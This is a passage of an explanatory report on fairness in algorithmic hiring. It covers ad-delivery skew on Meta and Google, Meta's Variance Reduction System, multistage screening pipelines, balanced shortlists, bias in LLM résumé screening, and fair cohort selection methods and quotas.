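The problem can also arise without a gap between men and women. If the shop outbids the employer for both mothers and fathers, a comparison of men with women may show no difference even though parents of both sexes rarely see the job ad.

### Prices and predictions

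Researchers had found skewed advertising before anyone proved these theorems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reviews several of their studies, including a 2015 study in which Datta and colleagues found that women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. That finding alone doesn't establish whether advertisers, the platform or competition caused the difference.

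Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advertiser that clearly had no preference between men and women. They ran an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries, aimed at both sexes. Over 20% more men than women saw it. The women who did see it were more likely than the men to click, so a lack of interest can't explain the gap. The gap arose because other advertisers competed harder for women, which made women more expensive to reach. A system that looked for the cheapest audience therefore took the advertiser's budget and spent more of it on men. This is the closest real-world counterpart to the case of Ruth and Dan.

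Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, showed that the platform's own predictions matter too. They ran different advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience and compared who saw them. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached audiences that were up to 90% male, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached audiences that were up to 85% female. A difference in the price of reaching men and women can't easily explain why the two skewed in opposite directions. In another test, they made the images almost fully transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. Delivery was still skewed in the same direction as with visible images, which means that Facebook's system was using the image itself to predict who would be interested, and not just learning from people's reactions.

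Meta's auction combines both causes in one formula. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give it as

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $10 for a click and the quality score is 0. If the platform predicts that 2% of both men and women will click, the employer's total value is 0.20 for everyone. A rival whose total is 0.15 for men and 0.30 for women then wins only the auctions for women, and competition alone causes the difference. If the rival's total is instead 0.15 for everyone, but the platform predicts that only 1% of women will click on the employer's ad, the employer's total for women falls to 0.10 and it loses those auctions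 because of the prediction alone.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the predictions rest on a stereotype, one component is at fault and the platform can correct it. If the cause is price, every component may be fair, and someone has to change how they combine. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that men and women may also really differ in how often they click on a given advertisement. In this intermediate case, accurate predictions would still skew delivery, and forcing equal delivery would reduce clicks.

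### What Meta changed

In June 2022, Meta settled a US government lawsuit accusing it of discrimination in housing advertisements. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed. According to the Justice Department, Meta also stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing advertisements and built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce disparities in who sees them. Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026.

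VRS works on the result of the auction. It compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the eligible audience, those who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta. If men received 50% of the eligible audience's recent impressions (single showings of any advertisement) but only 40% of this advertisement's impressions, the variance is 10%, roughly the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men. VRS then raises or lowers bids to close the gap. For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required a variance of at most 10% by gender for 91.7% of advertisements, and by estimated race for 81%. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it later added age.

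VRS measures final delivery, so it can counteract a gap without establishing whether prices or predictions caused it. But it compares broad groups, so the employer who reaches few mothers could still pass. It also counts impressions, not people. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The settlement also gives every advertisement equal weight, however many people it reaches. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, a platform could meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues found no evidence that Meta does this.

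They also tested the system from outside. In each of 36 paired experiments, they ran the same advertisement twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20. They labeled one run as housing, which switches VRS on, and left the label off the other. The advertisements promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and none was for housing. The target audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

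In all 18 experiments that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. There was less to correct for gender, where the variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 cases. These figures may somewhat overstate the effect of VRS. Outsiders can't see the eligible audience, so Imana and colleagues estimated its makeup from the average delivery of the advertisements that ran with VRS, and the delivery of those advertisements was bound to be fairly close to its own average.

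With VRS on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. For the hair product, whose audience without VRS was disproportionately Black and female, both groups under comparison saw the advertisement less in four of six experiments, including the group that had started behind. RandomizeThenClassify also reduces showings, since it makes Ruth and Dan equal mainly by showing the advertisements to Dan less often.

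VRS also seemed much weaker outside housing. The hair product's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with the housing label. With an employment or credit label it was 55–60% Black, so most of the skew remained. This comparison used one advertisement and three repetitions, so it is weak evidence about job advertising in general. But the settlement's targets apply only to housing, and Meta had published none for the other categories. Meta has since replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services, according to its *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025).

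European equality bodies have ruled against Meta over job advertisements without needing to find an advertiser who preferred men or women. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed advertisements on Facebook and specified only that they should go to adults who lived in or had recently been in the country. Facebook's algorithm chose which of those adults saw them. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported for CNN. In October 2025, France's rights watchdog called the system indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

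### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. With separate budgets, the system can no longer spend women's share of the money on men when women cost more to reach. Platforms forbid US advertisers to target housing, job or credit advertisements by demographic group, so advertisers can't split these budgets themselves, but Meta could do it for them.

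Corpus and Koenecke tested budget splitting in a real Google Search campaign for a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. For 31 weeks in 2024, the agency had run two campaigns with the same text and search terms, which differed only in what Google's bidding system tried to maximize. Men received 55.0% of the impressions with a known gender when the goal was clicks and 48.6% when it was further action on the agency's website. The choice of goal may therefore have been enough to change who saw the advertisement. Men clicked more often in the campaign aimed at clicks, which fits that explanation, but the researchers couldn't see inside the auction to confirm it.

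They then spent equal amounts on men and women for six weeks. In the clicks campaign, men's share of spending fell from 56.3% to 49.9%, but their share of impressions fell only to 52.2%, because women cost more to reach. In the other campaign, men's share of impressions rose to 52.6%, so equal spending created a skew toward men that hadn't been there before. Equal budgets stop money from moving toward the cheaper group, but the same amount still buys more impressions in that group. To equalize impressions, an advertiser has to keep adjusting the budgets as prices change.

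Google doesn't assign a gender to every user, so campaigns aimed only at men or only at women miss unlabeled users. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary. When they included this group alongside men in some campaigns and alongside women in others, costs fell, but men's share of impressions in the clicks campaign barely changed, from 55.0% to 54.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

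## Screening in stages

A job applicant usually has to get through several decisions. An employer reads the application, sets a test, holds interviews and then makes offers. Bower and colleagues call this sequence a filtering pipeline. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied records from eight US technology companies, where the average posting drew 233 applicants. About 36 passed the first screening, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received an offer.

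Unlike two committees that both judge every loan application, the later stages of a pipeline evaluate only the people who passed the earlier ones, and those people are no longer a cross-section of everyone who applied.

### Small gaps multiply

A group's chance of an offer is the product of its pass rates at each stage, so the ratio between two groups' chances is the product of their pass-rate ratios. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, and women pass each of three stages at 85% of the men's rate.

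| Stage | Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Men left | Women left | Impact ratio at this stage | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 40% | 34% | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Test | 50% | 42.5% | 200 | 145 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Interview | 50% | 42.5% | 100 | 61 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is far below 0.8. To reach 0.8 overall, three equally skewed stages would each need a ratio of about 0.93, and five would each need about 0.96. Gaps that small are hard to detect near the end of a pipeline, where an employer may be choosing two people out of seven.

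Gaps at different stages can also offset each other. If women pass the first stage at 0.75 times the men's rate and the second at 1.2 times, the overall ratio is 0.9, so the whole process passes the four-fifths rule even though the first stage fails it.

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one describes the people who reached that stage. A vendor who tests an interview model on all applicants may get a different figure. Suppose the first stage demands more of women than of men. The women who get through will be stronger on average than the men, so an unbiased second stage will pass a larger share of them. An auditor who looked only at the second stage would find an advantage for women, even though it results from the stricter standard they faced at the first.

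### When equal opportunity carries through

Bower and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of equal opportunity that lets an employer compensate for known bias. It requires qualified members of a minority to succeed at a rate at least 1 + ε times that of qualified members of the majority. The minority's rate must therefore be at least equal to the majority's if ε is 0, and at least 20% higher if ε is 0.2.

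Call people "able" if they would do the job well. For each group,

Pr(hired | able) = Pr(interviewed | able) × Pr(hired | able and interviewed).

If the first factor is at least 1 + ε times as large for the minority as for the majority, and the second at least 1 + δ times, then able members of the minority get the job at a rate at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the rate for able members of the majority. So if each stage treats able members of both groups equally, they get the job at the same rate.

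In their example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for 2 jobs, and the company interviews 20 of them. The same share of each group is able, and the company chooses only able people at both stages. The table gives the average results when the company favors or disfavors the minority by a factor of 3 at one stage or both.

| Minority's relative rate at interview stage | Minority's relative rate at hiring stage | Majority interviewed | Minority interviewed | Majority hired | Minority hired |
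|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 15 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The first two rows end with the same hires, so on average it doesn't matter at which stage the company makes the correction. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may accept a preference in interviews more readily than one in hiring, and that recruiting more minority applicants would have the same effect. In the last two rows, one stage undoes the other, and the minority gets a tenth of the jobs on average (0.2 out of 2), the same as with no preference.

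The averages in the last row hide cases in which no minority applicant gets an interview, so the hiring stage has no one from the minority to favor. This happens about 48% of the time if each minority applicant has the same small chance of an interview, independently of the others.

The proof also needs a strong assumption, as Bower and colleagues point out. It measures the fairness of the interview stage by how that stage treats people who can do the job, but a screener may select for something else, such as a good résumé. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups can do a job. In the first group, 90 of them have a résumé that qualifies for an interview. In the second, 60 do, perhaps because fewer had advice on writing one. The screener interviews everyone with a qualifying résumé, and the employer hires every able person who comes to an interview.

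Each stage selects everyone in both groups who meets its definition of qualified, so each satisfies equal opportunity under that definition. Yet 90% of the able people in the first group get the job, compared with only 60% in the second.

The assumption is reasonable when one organization runs both stages, because it can tell its screeners to look for people who would do the job well. It is less reasonable when an outside vendor screens résumés by its own standard. The employer is also unlikely to notice the problem, since the 40 able people missing from the second group never reach an interview. To find them, it would have to interview some applicants whose résumés fail the screen.

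### Fair at every stage, or only at the end

A regulator could demand fairness at every stage or only in the final result. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) compares the two. It calls a process locally fair if it satisfies a group definition of fairness, such as demographic parity, at every stage, and globally fair if the final selection satisfies it. Local fairness is the same whether the groups are compared among all applicants or only among those who reached the stage. If the same share of men and women have passed so far, equal pass rates at the next stage keep those shares equal.

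Local fairness therefore implies global fairness. The résumé example doesn't contradict this, because Emelianov and colleagues use the same standard of a good candidate at every stage. The reverse doesn't hold, since unfairness at one stage can offset unfairness at another.

In their model, the employer has a limited number of places at each stage and learns more about candidates as they advance. It wants the highest possible precision, the share of selected people who are good candidates. Local fairness can lower precision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group are good candidates, and the employer can hold 60 interviews and must hire 20 men and 20 women. Résumés show exactly which men are good but give no information about the women, while an interview shows whether any candidate is good.

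If only the final result has to be fair, the firm can interview 20 good men and 40 women, about 20 of whom will be good, so all 40 hires are good. If it must also interview equal numbers of men and women, it interviews 30 of each. Only about 15 of those women are good, so the firm fills the other five places for women with candidates who aren't, and precision falls to 87.5%. The ten extra interviews with men don't help, because the firm still hires only 20 men.

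For real data, Emelianov and colleagues find the best selection rule with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums. A candidate's chance of selection is a product of the chances at each stage, which a linear program can't handle directly, so they use cumulative chances as the variables. If half the applicants with a certain résumé get an interview, and 40% of those who then interview in a certain way get an offer, the variables are 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 and 0.4. Precision, the number of places and the fairness conditions then all become weighted sums. The only further condition is that a candidate's cumulative chance never rises from one stage to the next.

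The method assumes that the employer knows exactly how candidates' features relate to their quality. Each additional yes-or-no feature also doubles the number of types of candidate, so the method quickly becomes unwieldy. Emelianov and colleagues kept six such features from each of three public datasets, on income, reoffending and credit. They split the features artificially into two stages and selected 30% of people at the end.

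They define the price of local fairness as the precision of the best globally fair rule divided by that of the best locally fair one. Choosing at random is always locally fair, so when 30% of people succeed, the price can be at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The highest price they measured was 1.6. They describe this as a 60% loss of precision, but it means the globally fair rule is 60% more precise than the locally fair one, so requiring local fairness reduces precision by 37.5%.

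Requiring fairness only in the final result could also allow very unequal treatment at earlier stages. In the worst cases, the first-stage pass rate under the best globally fair rule was 60 percentage points higher for one group than for the other.

The effect of local fairness depended largely on when the decision-maker learned which group a person belonged to. If it knew from the start, requiring local fairness usually made selection only slightly worse, but a rule that was fair only at the end could treat groups very unequally at the first stage. If it found out at the second stage, local fairness made selection worse by a larger amount, because the decision-maker had to be cautious about everyone at the first stage. The globally fair rule was also closer to fair at the first stage in this case. Emelianov and colleagues conclude that early stages can be made fairer either by requiring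 fairness there or by hiding group membership at the start, for example by removing gender from résumés. In a few cases neither approach worked well, and even approximate fairness at the first stage made selection much worse.

If only the job matters to applicants, there is little reason to accept this tradeoff, and the men in the example lose nothing of value when the firm interviews fewer of them. But some stages matter in themselves. Emelianov and colleagues mention New York's stop-question-and-frisk policing, in which officers investigate people more closely at each step. If police arrested equal shares of two groups but stopped one of them far more often, the people they stopped for no reason would still have a complaint.

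### What a later stage can and cannot repair

Many employers already have a series of tests and can't easily replace them. In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) ask how such an employer can satisfy equal opportunity by changing only who moves on after each test. They assume the last stage is an expensive interview that reveals who is qualified.

In one of their examples, everyone qualified in group A passes a test, but only 80% of those qualified in group B do. Half of the unqualified people in each group also pass. The table shows the results of applying three rules to 100 people in each group, half of them qualified.

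| Who gets an interview | Qualified people from A | Qualified people from B | All interviews | Share of interviews with qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes | 50 | 40 | 140 | 64.3% |
| 80% of those who pass in A, all who pass in B | 40 | 40 | 125 | 64.0% |
| All who pass in A, everyone in B | 50 | 50 | 175 | 57.1% |

The last two rules both satisfy equal opportunity. Blum and colleagues prove that the second is more precise, and that in general an employer gets the highest precision by randomly turning away some of those who pass in the groups that the tests favor. But the second rule makes the groups equal by rejecting ten qualified people from A, which helps nobody in B. The third rule requires 50 more interviews than the second, but it finds the ten qualified people in B whom the test missed, because a later stage can correct an earlier mistake only for people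 who reach it.

Without a fairness rule, the outcome could be much worse. Among those who pass, 67% of people from A and 62% of people from B are qualified. An employer with plenty of applicants and costly interviews would do best to interview only people from A, so a gap of five percentage points would exclude everyone from B.

With several tests, the employer has more choices. Blum and colleagues describe two tests, each of which works better for a different group. The first passes 75% of qualified people and no unqualified people in A, and 50% of qualified people and 25% of unqualified people in B. The second has the same rates with the groups swapped. Under all four rules below, everyone who reaches the interview is qualified.

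| Who moves on | Share of qualified people interviewed, in both groups | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes both tests | 37.5% | Only at the end |
| The same, with random rejections that equalize the groups after each test | 25% | At each test |
| Everyone who passes, plus half of those who fail the test that suits their group less | 56.25% | At each test |
| Everyone who passes the test that suits their group, whatever their result on the other | 75% | Only at the end |

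Requiring fairness at each test lowers the highest possible share of qualified people who get through from 75% to 56.25%, but precision stays at 100%. Blum and colleagues prove that, in general, requiring equal opportunity at every stage does not lower precision compared with requiring it only at the end, although fewer qualified people may get through.

This is compatible with the loss of precision that Emelianov and colleagues measured, because their employer must fill a fixed number of places from a fixed pool. An employer who can always find more applicants can turn away some qualified ones without losing precision, but if the pool is limited, less suitable people take their places. Emelianov and colleagues also prove that when the number of final places is fixed, maximizing precision is the same as maximizing the share of qualified people who get through.

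All these repairs treat people with the same test result differently because of their group, which may be illegal. Blum and colleagues show how limiting a group-blind rule can be. Suppose a test passes every qualified person in A, half of those in B and nobody unqualified. Any advantage a common rule gives people who pass helps A more than B, so the employer can achieve equal opportunity only by ignoring the test. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) studies employers who can give each applicant several tests, whose results are noisier for one group than another. Blum and colleagues say its analysis shows that equal opportunity then requires a different threshold for each group.

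A stricter definition, equalized odds, also requires that unqualified people advance at the same rate in every group. Blum and colleagues show that requiring this at every stage can make good tests useless. If a test can't separate qualified from unqualified people in group B, the employer may not use it to separate them in A either. If each of two tests has this defect for a different group, the employer has to ignore both. Yet the employer could satisfy equalized odds in the final result by judging each group only on the test that works for it.

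### Balanced shortlists

A later stage can also undo an earlier correction, even if the later stage is unbiased. Some technology companies try to hire more women by shortlisting equal numbers of men and women, from whom a hiring manager then chooses. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the effect of such a rule from about 799,000 applications for 3,608 jobs. They trained one model to predict recruiters' screening decisions and another to predict managers' decisions, then simulated hiring for jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

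Women made up 31% of applicants on average, 50% of the balanced shortlists and 41% of the finalists. For engineering and technical jobs the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. These estimates assume a manager who holds men and women to the same standard.

Women's share falls again because a balanced shortlist has to go further down the ranking of women than of men, so the women on it have lower average scores from the screening algorithm. If the manager's judgment is unrelated to those scores, women get half the jobs. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, the balanced shortlist changes nothing, because the best candidates are the same people as before. In the companies' data, the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the managers' averaged 0.43, and it was higher in finance and engineering, where résumés show more of the relevant skills, than in legal work and public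 relations. The policy may therefore have the least effect in technical fields where women are scarcest.

An unbiased manager can easily look biased in this situation. If women are half of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists, the impact ratio for the manager's stage is 41/59, or about 0.69, which is below the four-fifths threshold. But over the whole process, women advance at about 1.5 times the men's rate, because shortlisting strongly favored them. Under demographic parity, this is unfair to men, but a company that thinks past discrimination has kept women from applying may see it as a partial correction.

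Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a screening algorithm that also predicts the manager's scores. It still picks equal numbers of men and women, but chooses them so that the manager's predicted scores for the two groups are as similar as possible. In simulations, this led to a higher share of women among hires than any of the six other rules they tried, with little loss of quality. A rule that matched the shortlist's gender balance to the applicant pool's slightly reduced women's share, because recruiters had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men. The companies' data didn't include job performance, so the quality figures are based on simulated values. The simulations also assume that managers don't change their behavior when they learn how the company built the shortlist.

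The model supports a more general reason to avoid an algorithm that copies the manager, which is that an employer learns more about a candidate from two equally accurate judgments if they don't share the same errors. But many companies train screening algorithms on past human decisions, and managers often want a tool that chooses as they would.

### Pipelines that contain language models

Most tests of language models in hiring cover one decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of résumés with names that suggested different races, using 24,024 paired job postings per model. The direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer generations of models. Upgrading the model at one stage may therefore reverse the bias there and change the result of the whole pipeline, even if the other stages stay the same.

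Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied a pipeline in which one model summarizes a résumé and another uses the summary to judge the applicant. They gave each résumé eight different names, suggesting men and women of four racial or ethnic groups, and had four models from 2024 write nearly a million summaries. Each summary contained three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

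The facts hardly changed with the name, but the assessments varied, mostly in a small number of extreme cases and especially in the models with public weights. When a language model then made hiring judgments, these differences changed some of its decisions, but not consistently for or against any group.

Group measures can miss this completely. Suppose an auditor submits each of 100 résumés under two names, with nothing else different, and the name changes the decision for ten of them, five in favor of each name. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But all ten cases violate individual fairness, because the distance between the two versions of each résumé is 0.

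Hiding names from the second model wouldn't solve the problem. Nghiem and colleagues told the first model to refer to applicants neutrally, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name, but the name could still affect the decision through the wording of the assessment.

An employer can measure what one stage contributes by randomizing it and following applicants through to the final hiring decision. *Better Together* (2025) does this for an AI interview that takes place before recruiters review the applications. One experiment randomizes which applicants are invited to the interview, and another randomizes whether recruiters see the resulting report. In both, the hiring manager makes the final decision without knowing which group each applicant was in.

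The order of human and machine decisions may also matter. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. AI matching alone produced lists that were less fair by gender than those from recruiters who searched by hand. But the fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked through the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

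## When a person's result depends on who else was selected

In Dwork and Ilvento's cohort selection problem, an employer must choose exactly k people from N applicants. The selection must be fair, meaning that the chances of being chosen for any two applicants u and v differ by at most D(u,v).

The obvious method, running a fair classifier on people as they apply and stopping when the places are full, gives early applicants an advantage. Suppose five equally qualified people apply for one job, and the classifier accepts each with probability 0.5. The first applicant's chance of getting the job is 0.5. The second is considered only if the classifier rejects the first, so their chance is 0.25. The third has a chance of 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. The fifth also has a chance of 0.0625, because the firm takes them if the first four are rejected. The first applicant is therefore eight times as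 likely as the last to get the job, even though the classifier is fair in isolation. People with friends at a company tend to hear about openings early, so they benefit even if nobody there favors them.

### Shuffling and weighing

Dwork and Ilvento give two methods that restore fairness when the employer has all the applications before it decides. The first is PermuteThenClassify:

1. Put the applicants in random order.
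2. Run the fair classifier on each in turn, and give a place to everyone it accepts until the places are full.
3. If the number of people left ever equals the number of places left, accept all of them.

In the example, each of the five applicants now has a 0.2 chance of selection. The method is fair to any two people u and v because every possible order can be paired with the one in which they trade positions. If u comes before v in the first order, the people ahead of u are the same as those ahead of v in the second. The classifier is then as likely to reach u in the first order as v in the second, so any gap between their chances comes only from its probabilities of selecting them, p_u and p_v. If u comes after v, v's result affects whether a place is left for u, but in the other order u's result affects v in the same way. Dwork and Ilvento show that the gap is at most |p_u − p_v| in this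 case too. All orders are equally likely, so the overall gap is also within that limit.

The method wastes information when the classifier is too strict for the number of places. If the classifier accepts about five people and the employer needs fifty, most places go to whoever is at the end of the shuffled list.

WeightedSampling, the second method, draws one set from all the possible sets of k people, with probability proportional to the set's weight. A set's weight is the sum of its members' scores, and a person's score is the classifier's chance of accepting them. The scores of all the applicants must add up to at least 1. Without this requirement, an applicant with a tiny score would be certain of a place if everyone else scored 0.

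Dwork and Ilvento expected WeightedSampling to choose better people than PermuteThenClassify in most cases, but to be slow because there are so many possible sets. Both expectations look doubtful, because WeightedSampling is equivalent to awarding one place with a chance proportional to score and filling the rest by lottery. This is quick but makes little use of the scores. If 100 people with scores that total 20 apply for 20 places, someone with a score of 0.6 has a 21.6% chance of a place, and someone with a score of 0.1 has a 19.6% chance.

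### The best fair cohort, and what it costs

In *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2020) looked for the method that selects a group with the highest expected total score, without letting any two people's chances of selection differ by more than their scores do. The method doesn't need to know the similarity metric, because if the original scores are fair, selection chances that are no further apart are fair too.

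The solution adjusts the scores until they add up to k, then uses the results as each person's chance of a place. If the total starts below k, it adds the same amount to every score but stops each one at 1. If the total starts above k, it subtracts the same amount from every score but stops each one at 0.

A rounding procedure then fills exactly k places while preserving those chances. It takes two people at a time. If their chances are 0.5 and 0.3, one ends up with 0.8 and the other with 0. The first person gets the 0.8 with probability 5/8, so their overall chance is still 0.5. If two chances add up to more than 1, one person's chance becomes 1 and the other person keeps the remainder. The procedure continues until everyone has either 1 or 0.

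Bairaktari and colleagues compare the methods on three candidates for two places. The table adds a plain lottery.

| Method | Chance of a place, score 0.5 (two people) | Chance of a place, score 1 (one person) | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| WeightedSampling | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1.375 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 0.542 | 0.917 | 1.458 |
| Best fair method | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 |

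In this case fairness doesn't lower the total, because no pair of candidates has a total above 1.5, but it usually does. With two places and scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, an employer who took the top two would get a total of 1.5. The best fair method adds 0.025 to each score to set that candidate's chance of selection, and gets 1.3175 on average, about 12% less. A better pool of applicants can also produce a slightly worse cohort. If the weakest candidate improves from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected total falls to 1.2975, because the two weaker candidates together now take more of the places, and the stronger candidates' chances can't exceed theirs by more than the gaps in scores.

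These totals assume that the scores measure what the employer wants. When they may not, Bairaktari and colleagues suggest the more cautious goal of keeping everyone's chance as high as possible relative to their score. If the scores total more than k, the method multiplies them all by the same factor instead of subtracting. For one place and scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, subtracting leaves the first candidate with no chance, while multiplying leaves them with an 11% chance.

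Both goals treat a cohort's value as the sum of its members' values, even when their skills overlap. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) instead measures how much each candidate is expected to add to the selected set, but it uses this measure to assess fairness, not to enforce it.

### When the employer can't shuffle

An employer who must answer each applicant immediately has fewer options. If applicants arrive in random order and the employer knows how many will come, PermuteThenClassify works without the shuffle. If the employer knows the total but the order may favor some people, the employer can draw the winning positions at random in advance, say the 4th, 9th and 17th applicants, which is fair but ignores ability.

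Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair method exists if the order may favor some people and the total number of applicants is unknown. An employer with ten places has to accept all of the first ten applicants, since there might not be an eleventh. If an eleventh arrives, their chance of acceptance is 0, while everyone before them had a chance of 1. Only a distance of 1 between them could justify that difference. Dwork and Ilvento say that letting the employer occasionally leave places empty doesn't solve the problem once the method has to work for many possible numbers of applicants.

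Bairaktari and colleagues avoid it by letting the employer keep some people on hold. The employer may reject people along the way but accepts nobody until everyone has applied, so strong candidates may leave before then. Their method puts people with nearly equal scores in the same band and keeps a few of them at random to represent the rest. With 20 places and bands 0.01 wide, it never keeps more than 140 people on hold, even if a million apply, and the difference between any two people's chances exceeds the permitted gap by at most 0.01. The guarantee on quality is much weaker, since the expected total score could be up to 4.2 lower than under the best fair method, out of a possible 20.

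Order can also matter when the employer already has every application. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés and found that a model's choice between two résumés depended significantly on which came first. Shuffling each pair would give two equally qualified people the same chance of the more favorable place in the order, but it wouldn't remove a preference for one group. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models don't reliably abstain when asked to rank equally qualified candidates, and that they select people from different demographic groups at different rates.

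### Quotas

Many organizations must also fill a minimum share of their places from one group. Suppose a college has 20 places and must give at least half of them to a group with 10 applicants. The other group has 50 applicants and the same range of ability, so each member of the smaller group has five equally able counterparts in the larger one.

All 10 members of the smaller group are guaranteed a place. The other 50 people share the remaining 10 places, so their average chance is 1/5, and at least one of them has a chance of 1/5 or less. An equally able member of the smaller group has a chance of 1. The metric requires these two people to have equal chances, but the quota creates a gap of at least 4/5. Without the quota, the college could have given all 60 people a chance of 1/3.

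No algorithm can avoid this, because the quota itself conflicts with individual fairness. Dwork and Ilvento prove a more general limit. If each member of one group has a counterpart in the other, the groups' average chances of selection can't differ by more than the average distance between counterparts. Their example is a university with 550 places, 100 applicants who can pay full tuition and 1,000 who can't. The average distance between counterparts is 0.15, so the university can admit at most about 64 of the paying students on average, or 11.6% of the class. If its budget requires 80, it can't satisfy individual fairness.

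There are still good arguments for quotas on group grounds. One is that a place may be worth more to members of a disadvantaged group. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) gives the example of talented but poor students who gain more than anyone else from university. In its model, the more weight a decision-maker puts on fairness relative to total benefit, the higher the selection rate should be for the disadvantaged group. But the argument depends on selection being a benefit. The paper also gives the example of a mortgage, which can harm people who can't repay it and lose their homes.

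Another argument is that a cohort has value as a whole. A college may want students to meet people from different backgrounds, and a lottery among equally able applicants might by chance produce a class with little variety. A third argument is that equal measured ability may hide unequal opportunity. This is an objection to the metric, since two people with the same test score may not be alike if one had far less help.

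The further a quota departs from a group's share of applicants, the more unequal it makes individuals' chances. If the college reserved a sixth of its places for the smaller group, which makes up a sixth of the pool, everyone could still have the same chance. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) shows that this can work on a larger scale, using algorithms that choose a series of panels, each approximately proportional to the population, while giving every citizen the same overall chance of serving. A quota of half the places for a sixth of the applicants needs a much stronger justification than a proportional one.

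### Equal chances of joining, unequal chances afterwards

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies cohort pipelines, in which one stage selects a cohort of people and the next scores each member, with scores that may depend on who else is in the cohort. Its main example is a company that hires a team and later promotes the team's best performer. The question here is which people pass a stage together, rather than how many from each group pass.

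In the extreme case, 20 equally able people belong to four fixed teams of five, and the company hires one team at random. The manager then promotes all five people if they are the first team and nobody otherwise. Both stages look fair, since everyone has the same 25% chance of being hired and the manager treats all members of the hired team alike. Yet members of the first team have a 25% chance of promotion, because they are always promoted if hired, while everyone else has no chance. When colleges decide independently, the combined gap can't exceed the sum of the separate gaps. Here both separate gaps are 0, but the combined gap is 0.25.

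Ordinary promotion rules can cause a milder version of the same problem. In one example from Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, Alice and Frank are both rated 0.8 for qualification on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice's team averages 0.6 and includes someone equally qualified. Frank's team averages 0.4, and he is its strongest member. Each team promotes one person and favors its best members as much as individual fairness within the team allows. Alice's chance of promotion is 35% and Frank's is 57%. If the company instead pays everyone on a team an equal bonus based on the team's average, Alice gets 60 and Frank gets 40.

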